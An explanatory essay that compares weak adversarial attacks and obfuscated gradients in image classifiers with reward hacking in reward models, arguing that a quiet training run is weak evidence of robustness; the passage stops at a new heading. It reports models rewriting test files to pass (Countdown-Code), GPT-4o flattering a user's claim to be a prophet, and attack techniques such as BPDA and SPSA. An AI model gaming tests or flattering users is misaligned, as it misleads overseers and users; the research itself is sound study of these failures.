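# Weak attacks, obfuscated gradients and what they suggest about reward hacking

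## The comparison and the terms it needs

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so training can also produce bad answers that score well. Researchers call this reward hacking. A reward model may be flawed even if a team trains a language model against it and finds hardly any reward hacking in the results.

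Inferences of roughly this kind have some acceptance in the field. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) described the time until reward hacking appears in training as the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. By this measure, the longer hacking takes to appear, the more robust the reward model is.

In the second half of the 2010s, many groups published methods for making image classifiers hard to fool, and reported success when their tests found few errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to such testing, reports that other researchers soon showed most of these papers to be wrong. The tests had often been too weak to find errors that were already there. A short or cautious training run may be a weak test of a reward model in the same sense. Judging whether it is requires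 some terms from both fields.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has found by searching for one a model gets wrong, often an ordinary input with slight changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. AlexNet then labelled a varied set of the altered photographs as ostriches.

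How a change is chosen matters more than its size, so a tester who tries only random noise can mistake a fragile network for a robust one. On a small network for handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues then used an optimization routine to search for the smallest change to each digit that would cause an error. With changes averaging 0.058, the network got every digit wrong.

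An attack is a search of this sort, and three things define it: its method, the inputs it may use, and its budget of computation. One of the cheapest is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The attack moves every pixel once, by $\varepsilon$, in that direction. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to many tiny changes adding up. In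 a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the changes sum to $\varepsilon m n$, and an image has many inputs. Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack on the same principle. It takes many small steps and moves the image back whenever a step leaves the permitted region.

The permitted region is part of the threat model, which states what an attacker knows and which inputs it may use. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal, such as causing any wrong label or one particular wrong label. For images, the altered input must usually lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a real one, on the assumption that such a small change leaves the correct label the same. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a given attack. It is easy to leave out which attack was used, but the figure means little without it.

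The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers on the inputs the attack finds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

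The inner maximum is the attack, which searches the set $S$ of allowed changes for the $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack found. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this kind of training cut a network's error rate on fast-gradient inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result covers only one attack, which takes little compute, and as Mądry and colleagues noted, one can never be certain that a given attack has found the worst possible input.

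### Reward models, policies and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three basic steps (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human preferences between pairs of responses and train a reward model on them. Then they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

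The reward model is usually itself a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a response into a single number. Its training data are triples: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that the annotator preferred, and a response $y_\ell$ that the annotator rejected. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\big)\big]$$

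where $R_\theta$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when preferred responses outscore rejected ones by a clear margin. It involves only the pairs in the dataset. For kinds of response that no annotator ever saw, nothing in the formula fixes what the score should be, and Bukharin and colleagues trace many failures of reward models to exactly such responses. Some reward models learn from labels of correctness instead of preferences, and a process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

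The language model in training is the policy. In each round it writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO adjusts the policy so that the better-scoring responses become more probable. Most developers also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The full objective is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

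with $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical distributions over responses, and it becomes large when the policy puts much probability on text that the starting model would almost never produce. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Developers pay it because optimization without restraint can go badly off the rails: Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and floods of special characters.

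Reward hacking can also resemble good behavior. Lambert describes a related failure in which GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that reward supportiveness over accuracy can reinforce such flattery. An exploit is a response, or a kind of response, that scores well on the reward but badly on what the reward was meant to measure.

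Recognizing an exploit requires a measure of quality other than the reward used in training. Experiments use a gold reward for this, either a stronger model or a human judgment that is treated as correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two rewards over the course of training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result as a curve in which gold reward first grows roughly with the square root of the policy's allowed divergence from its starting point, then peaks and declines.

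### Where the two sides match

In both adversarial attacks and reward hacking, a procedure selects inputs based on the output of a learned function, and this selection exposes the function's errors.

| Image classifiers | Reward models |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Reward model |
| Attack | Optimizer that trains the policy |
| Adversarial example | Exploit |
| Limit on the size of the change | KL penalty |
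| High robust accuracy | Low hacking rate |

The hacking rate is the share of a trained policy's responses that are exploits. Some researchers treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack on the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a "Hacker" policy to search a frozen reward model for weaknesses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies adversarial training, a defense against such attacks, to reward models. A language-model judge preferred the policies trained with the resulting reward models.

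The comparison is inexact in several places, though, most of all in the choice of inputs. An image attacker starts from a real picture and may change it only slightly, while a policy composes its whole response and can write anything. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which strings that are not language still fool reward models. The KL penalty is a poor substitute for the image attacker's limit because it penalizes average drift and doesn't forbid any particular response. The policy's freedom also makes testing harder. A picture with invisible changes keeps its correct label, but the true quality of a newly written response has to be assessed separately, which is why the gold reward is necessary.

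Text also comes in whole words, so an attacker can't change a response by 0.007 in every dimension at once. Bukharin and colleagues name this discreteness as one reason why attacks on language models are hard to design. They add that a reward model's errors show up in comparisons, so a successful attack needs a pair of responses that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. An attack also searches specifically for errors, while reinforcement learning searches for high scores, which good answers can earn too.

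### Exploitability and hacking rate

Concluding that a reward model is sound because a training run shows little hacking confuses two quantities. Exploitability is a property of the reward, defined as how far one can raise it without real quality, over all the responses that the stated threat model allows. The hacking rate is how often one policy exploits the reward after one training run.

Suppose a reward model's only fault is that it adds three points to any answer longer than 1,000 words, regardless of content. (Real reward models also tend to favor length, though less crudely.) The policy starts out writing answers of 50 to 200 words and never strays far from that range. Reinforcement learning scores only what the policy writes, so the bonus never appears in any score and no update pushes the policy toward long answers. When training ends, the hacking rate is zero, but the reward model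 would still add three points to an answer over 1,000 words. If a different policy is trained against the same reward model and starts out writing a padded 1,100-word essay for one prompt in fifty, those essays collect the bonus, training makes them more common, and the hacking rate rises.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first of these ideas a formal version. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

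$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. In their example a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth one point. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (one point) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (no points), while the true values are one and two. A proxy that pays for attic and bedroom is unhackable. The definition makes no assumption about the path training takes, or whether training would ever arrive at the worse policy.

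Almost every reward fails this strict standard. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the central theorem that, on a sufficiently rich set of policies, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. For real reward models, it is therefore more useful to ask how bad the exploits are, and over which responses, than to ask whether the model is hackable at all.

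An experiment with a real loophole shows how much the hacking rate can change while the reward stays the same. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles presented as a small program and a test file, both of which the model could edit. The reward came from this test harness, which is simpler than a learned reward model. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test to pass. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat the first time, now cheated on 96.3% of problems, while Llama3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

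The hacking rate also depends on the kind of reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a model that hacked 52% of the tasks in one coding benchmark after training on deliberately hackable tasks, and 0.5% after standard coding training. Repairing the environment can also lower the rate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, found that hardening the environment removed 87.7% of exploits. Such figures should not be pooled, as the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns. It asks anyone who reports a rate to state, among other things, whether the model could inspect the tests and what counted as an exploit.

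Researchers can examine a reward model without training a policy. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of responses, each with one good response and one hacked one. The pairs cover 13 patterns of hacking, and the paper finds severe failures on some of these patterns. A fixed list of pairs is also a limited search, but it can include responses that a particular policy would never write.

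### The argument in four premises

The case against trusting a quiet training run has four premises.

1. **A search that finds no errors gives only a lower bound on the errors present.** Whatever the search finds is certainly there. About the rest it is silent, as the noise test was about the digit network.
2. **For image classifiers the gap between that bound and the truth was often large, and it went unnoticed.** Researchers reported robustness that stronger attacks later took away.
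3. **Mild reinforcement learning is a limited search of this kind.** "Mild" means few samples, few steps or a strong KL penalty.
4. **The exploits it misses matter, because longer training, a stronger policy or another optimizer will reach them.** In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the algorithm that best resisted one exploitable reward changed with the size of the model.

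These imply that a low hacking rate under mild training is only weak evidence that the reward model is robust. It is still some evidence, and the reward model may in fact be robust.

The first three premises concern what a training run can reveal about exploitability. Someone could accept all three and still be content with the reward model by denying premise 4. They would argue that training is not an adversary, and that an exploit only a determined attacker can find may never turn up in any policy that anyone trains.

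## What a failed attack does and does not show

The first premise is that a search for errors gives only a lower bound on the errors present. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this idea a precise form for image classifiers. They began with the quantity that ordinary training tries to keep low, the expected risk:

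$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell(m_\theta(x),y)$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the model, $D$ is the distribution that inputs and correct labels come from, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single input. A model with a low expected risk can still fail badly on some particular input. Where a single failure would be a catastrophe, the worst-case risk matters more:

$$\sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)} \ell(m_\theta(x),y)$$

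The supremum here is, loosely, the largest value over every input that could occur. Nobody can compute it for an image classifier, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A tester would also need the correct label for each image, which the classifier is meant to supply.

Uesato and colleagues therefore used a local version, the adversarial risk:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

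Because the images within $\epsilon$ of $x$, written $N_\epsilon(x)$, share its label, the search needs no new labels. The supremum is still too hard to compute exactly. In practice a tester runs one attack $f$, which returns the most damaging altered image it can find, and measures a surrogate risk:

$$\hat L(\theta,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y\big)$$

Obscurity is $L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta,f)$. It is high when a model has many adversarial examples that the attack $f$ fails to find.

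An ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of expected risk, so it may be too high or too low. The surrogate risk $\hat L$ can be lower than the adversarial risk $L$ but never higher, because any image an attack returns is one of the permitted images, and its loss cannot exceed the supremum over them. Adding test images makes the estimate of $\hat L$ more precise but doesn't bring $\hat L$ closer to $L$.

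The bias can be very large. Uesato and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, a photograph classifier with no defense, which scored 75% on unaltered images. One attack with a small budget left its accuracy at 72%. A different attack with a larger budget reduced it to 0%, under the same limit on how much pixels could change. A tester who stopped at the first result would have concluded that an undefended network was almost perfectly robust.

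The same gap causes trouble when developers use the surrogate as a target. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\hat L(\theta,f) = L(\theta) - \text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)$$

so a change to the model can lower the measured risk by removing errors or by making them harder for $f$ to find. A developer who keeps whatever lowers $\hat L$ cannot tell which has happened. No one has to intend this. It is enough that hiding errors from one attack is sometimes easier than removing them.

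### An attack that needs no gradients

To measure obscurity, Uesato and colleagues needed stronger attacks than earlier papers had used. Most of the earlier attacks relied on gradients, which a defense can make useless without removing the model's errors. The team used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimization method from 1992 that needs only the model's outputs.

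The attack tries to lower a margin $J(x)$, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is negative when the network gets the image wrong. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw $n$ random directions $v_1,\dots,v_n$. Each assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to every pixel value.
2. For each direction, move the whole image slightly forward and slightly backward along it, and compare the two margins:

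$$g_i = \frac{J(x+\delta v_i) - J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

3. Average the $g_i$ and move the image a step in the opposite direction, which should lower the margin.
4. If the image has left the permitted region, move it back to the nearest permitted point.

Each $g_i$ is a noisy estimate of the gradient and takes two evaluations of the model, however large the image is. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that the ordinary method of finite differences changes one input value at a time and needs two evaluations per value. For a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a single gradient takes about 300,000 evaluations. But SPSA has to average many estimates to reduce the noise, and Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per round for up to 100 rounds. They doubted that the choice of method mattered much, since any attack gives a valid lower bound.

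They then tested five defenses. SPSA was necessary for only two. The other three had gradients that an attacker could use if the attack accounted for the whole defended system.

| Defense | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | below 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% | Projected gradient descent through denoiser and classifier together |
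| Random resizing and padding | 36% | below 1% | Gradient steps on the average over the random choices |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

PixelDefend uses a generative model of images to make each input look more like an ordinary picture before it reaches the classifier. The denoiser, a network that cleans the input for the same purpose, had won a public competition. More than 100 attacks in that competition, all made without knowledge of the defense, did poorly against it. So more than 100 attacks can fail against a defense whose true robust accuracy is zero. A detector that flags improbable-looking images caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples, but none once the attack also searched for images the detector would rate as probable.

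Adversarially trained networks were the exception, as SPSA did slightly worse on them than the gradient attack. SPSA succeeded and the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues took this as evidence, though "far from conclusive", that projected gradient descent comes close to the worst case on such networks.

Uesato and colleagues picked four of the five defenses because they suspected obscurity and one because they did not, and all five results came out as they had predicted. This shows that the gap can account for nearly all of a reported figure, and that researchers can sometimes predict where it will appear. Because the sample was not random, it does not show how common such gaps were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran one fixed set of four attacks on 49 published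 networks. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in 48 cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had published, the defense that survived in 2018, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so it too had been somewhat overrated.

### Obscurity in a reward model

Uesato and colleagues remark that their ideas extend to reinforcement learning, but they give no formula for reward models. The version that follows is an adaptation of their definitions and does not come from their paper. Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, let $Q(x,y)$ be the response's true quality, and let $A(x)$ be the set of permitted responses. Exploitability is then

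$$X(R) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sup_{y\in A(x)}\big(R(x,y)-Q(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

An optimizer $f$, for instance PPO with a particular budget and KL penalty, produces a policy $\pi_f$. The responses of that policy give the measured value:

$$\hat X(R,f) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_f(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)-Q(x,y)\big]$$

The hidden remainder, $X(R)-\hat X(R,f)$, corresponds to obscurity. It cannot be negative as long as the policy produces only permitted responses.

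If the earlier reward model, which adds three points to any answer over 1,000 words, is otherwise exactly right, its exploitability is 3. A policy that writes answers of 50 to 200 words gives a measured value of 0, so all 3 points are hidden. If the developer forbids answers longer than 500 words, exploitability itself drops to 0, although the reward model is unchanged.

As the example suggests, exploitability is defined only for a given set of permitted responses. Hackability likewise depends on the set of permitted policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies, unlike the full set of stochastic policies, allows at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards. A claim that a reward model is robust needs a specified set of responses, just as a claim that an image classifier is robust needs a specified $\epsilon$.

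Subtracting $Q$ from $R$ also requires both to be on the same scale. A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every value of $R$ leaves the loss unchanged but raises $R-Q$ by 100. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* sets the starting policy's average score to zero for every reward model, then adjusts the scores so that their spread matches. Bukharin and colleagues measure both rewards in standard deviations from the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt.

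The gold reward can only approximate true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold and much smaller ones as proxies, and treated the gap between the two scores as a sign of how far the policy was exploiting the proxy. This gap is a measured value in the sense above. A response that both models overrate equally adds nothing to the gap, so even a perfect search can miss exploits if the gold reward is imperfect.

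A large gap isn't always an exploit, either. In the length example, an excellent long answer also receives three undeserved points, and no one would object to it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking should therefore include a threshold on true reward. The gap is also wide when the reward model gives a terrible response a mediocre score, but then something better always scores higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes the danger of reward hacking to bad responses that outscore the best one, and adds that a bad response with a middling score can still slow training. Bukharin and colleagues' test for a successful attack addresses both complications because it requires a response that scores above average on the reward model and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold reward. Restricting the supremum to such responses would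 bring the formula closer to what developers worry about.

Even with all of this fixed, reinforcement learning searches for a high $R$, while $X$ measures $R-Q$. Suppose a prompt has one response with score 10 and quality 10, and another with score 9 and quality 0. A perfect optimizer of $R$ picks the first, so longer training would not reveal the 9-point error in the second response's score.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, reached a similar distinction while studying simulators, which are learned models of an environment in which developers can train a policy cheaply. They judge a simulator $\widehat M$ of the real environment $M$ by its worst error over a set of policies,

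$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\widehat M)\big|$$

where $V_\pi$ is the value that policy $\pi$ obtains, and they propose the same approach for reward hacking. They also prove that finding the worst policy is equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem of its own, in which the reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. By that result reinforcement learning can serve as a thorough search for errors, but it has to be paid for finding them.

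### Would this test have found an error?

One adversarial example refutes the claim that a classifier is robust at that input, and anyone can check it. No number of failed attacks proves that the classifier is robust there. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that after a failed attack, the most one can say is that a specific attack found no adversarial example.

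Formal certificates are the exception. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an input alters the classifier's answer, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cohen and colleagues obtained one by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top answer has probability at least $p_A$, and every other answer has probability at most $p_B$, then no change smaller than

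$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The two probabilities come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with a confidence that the tester chooses in advance. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified 49% of answers as correct against changes of total size 0.5, and only 12% at size 3.

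An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For one network that reads handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a certified figure of 93.32% and measured 93.96% with their attacks, so the attacks can have missed few errors. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) points out that such guarantees hold only for a precisely defined threat model. For images, the distance $\epsilon$ defines the threat model. A reward model has no obvious equivalent, because a proof would need a formal account of the true quality of every permitted response.

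Sampling supports a weaker kind of assurance. If 1,000 random responses from a trained policy contain no exploit, the policy's hacking rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The hacking rate is an average, like expected risk, so random samples estimate it without bias, but they provide very little information about exploitability. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) showed how much the two can differ in simulated humanoids that had learned to stand. Random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find a starting position from which the humanoid fell, while a search guided by failures from earlier in training needed 33.

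For tests that fall between a proof and a sample, Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would have found errors if they existed. A tester can often judge this even though they usually cannot determine whether the model has errors. The researchers looked, for example, at whether success against the attack's stand-in target would carry over to the real model, and whether the function under attack was smooth enough for the search to follow.

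A clean result is stronger evidence against an exploit when the test was more likely to expose one. Suppose half of all reward models have a serious exploit. If a test would expose it nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance of an exploit from 50% to about 9%. If the test would expose it only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 47%. For the reward model with the length bonus, a policy that never writes more than 200 words had no chance of exposing the fault, so its clean result doesn't change the probability.

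## How defenses hid their errors from gradient attacks

Most tests of early image defenses used gradient attacks. These attacks can miss a nearby error when the gradient doesn't guide the search toward it. Such failures explain much of the gap that premise 2 describes and help explain why the gap went unnoticed.

Reinforcement learning never takes the gradient of a reward model's score with respect to the text, so exactly these mechanisms cannot keep it from finding the reward model's errors. The image cases are still useful because researchers worked out why the search had failed to find each defense's errors.

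### What a gradient attack relies on

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of the full permitted size. Projected gradient descent repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection back into the permitted region $B_\varepsilon(x)$. The attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss, while the single-step attack extrapolates from one point. Testers often start the attack from several random points and keep the result that is worst for the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes this method as the standard benchmark attack. Mądry and colleagues had argued that it is a "universal" first-order attack, roughly the best that a gradient-only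 search can do.

That argument holds only if the gradient is informative. If the gradient is zero, both attacks leave the image unchanged. If it points the wrong way, extra steps move the image further in the wrong direction. The gradient is the product of the derivatives of the network's successive layers, so a single layer with a derivative of zero makes the whole gradient zero.

### Defensive distillation

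Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that seemed to stop almost every attack at little cost. It changes the softmax, the last layer of a classifier, which turns one raw number per class (the logit $Z_i$) into a probability:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. The method has four steps:

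1. Train a first network at a high temperature, for example 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives each class.
3. Train a second network of the same size on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities carry more information than labels alone. For example, they can show that a badly written 7 also resembles a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to fit its training images less tightly and so react less to small changes.

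They tested the defense with an attack that uses gradients to pick the most influential pixels and changes up to 112 of them. The defense cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, that the defense also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

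Papernot and colleagues measured the gradients too. The distilled network's average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for an ordinary network. The researchers concluded that distillation had made the network smoother. They also argued that the method would not start an arms race, because the known attacks were approximately optimal against any model.

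Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, instead attributed the tiny gradients to large logits. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every logit by 100 before the softmax, and the network compensates by making its logits about 100 times larger. The average size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are no longer divided by 100, so the softmax saturates, giving one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0.

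Saturation can leave an attack with no gradient to follow. Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 5. The less likely class then has a probability of about 0.7%, and small changes to the image change that probability. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, the difference becomes 500 and the probability falls to about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to zero. The network still makes all the same errors, because its answer depends only on which logit is largest, and the multiplication doesn't change that.

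The remedy was to divide the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. With that and two smaller changes, Carlini and Wagner's attack made the network give 96.4% of the digits the wrong label they had chosen, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, but Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

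Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), avoids the softmax altogether. The attack there looks for a small change that also lowers

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

which reaches zero once the target class $t$ has the largest logit. It succeeded on every image, distilled network or not. Distillation did raise the size of the change required, from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, measured as Euclidean distance to a randomly chosen wrong class. That is a small benefit compared with the near-immunity that the first tests had suggested.

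Papernot and colleagues had also reported that their attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, from 91% of the time at $T=1$ to 25% at $T=5$ and 0.45% at $T=100$. Under the stronger attack, the correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network was −0.05. Raising the temperature had weakened the old attack without making the network more robust, even though such a steady trend would normally be good evidence that a defense works.

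Carlini and Wagner broke the defense a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin. When the margin was wide enough, the distilled network also misclassified nearly all of them.

Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* does not explain why. An attack can evidently have more than one weakness, and restoring its gradient does not turn a single step into a thorough search. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged that new attacks could evade the defense and proposed a modified version.

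### Shattered gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found similar failures in a group of newer defenses. A model has gradient masking when its gradients do not help an attacker even though its errors remain. They introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by how a defense is built, whether or not its designer intended it. They identified three kinds and gave an attack technique for each.

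Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They arise when a defense contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or when its arithmetic is numerically unstable.

A classifier reads a number $u$, gives it the score $s(u) = u - 0.5$, and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. A filter $r$ in front of it rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. The input is 0.56, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.12, so anything from 0.44 to 0.68 is allowed. The correct answer is positive throughout that range. The filter turns 0.56 into 0.6, and the classifier gets it right. To lower the score, the attacker computes

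$$\frac{ds}{dx} = s'(r(x))\cdot r'(x) = 1\cdot 0 = 0$$

because rounding is flat almost everywhere: 0.56 and 0.561 both become 0.6. The attack stays at 0.56 however many steps it takes, and it reports no error. Yet every permitted input below 0.55 gets the wrong answer, and the nearest of them is hardly more than 0.01 away.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) solves this by replacing the filter with a similar function that has a derivative, but only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The forward pass, which computes the answer, still uses the real filter. The rounding filter returns nearly what it receives, so the identity function, with derivative 1, works as the replacement. The gradient is now 1, and a full step down takes the input to 0.44. The real filter rounds that to 0.4, and the answer flips to negative.

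For any filter $g$ with $g(x)\approx x$ in front of a classifier $f$, the same trick gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of JPEG compression, which has no usable derivative because it rounds numbers. Compression returns almost the same picture, so the attacker can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. If the identity is a poor match for a defense, the attacker can use another smooth approximation. The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

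The attack must still run the actual defense in the forward pass, however. Suppose an attacker ignores the rounding filter and tries to push an input of 0.48 above the threshold. Moving it to 0.51 changes the bare classifier's answer, but the filter rounds 0.51 to 0.5, so the answer stays negative. Athalye and colleagues had the same problem with real defenses. When they used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and became many times less effective against another.

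That second defense was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors designed an attack for these codes and reported 50% accuracy under it, or 80% if they also trained the network on the examples the attack produced (adversarial training). Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% result. They then replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30% with adversarial training and 0% without it.

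Adversarial training on unencoded pixels keeps 47% accuracy under the same limit. Athalye and colleagues attribute the encoded network's lower accuracy to the weak attack used in training, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one. The weak attack inflated the reported accuracy and also made the network less robust than the simpler method would have.

### Stochastic gradients

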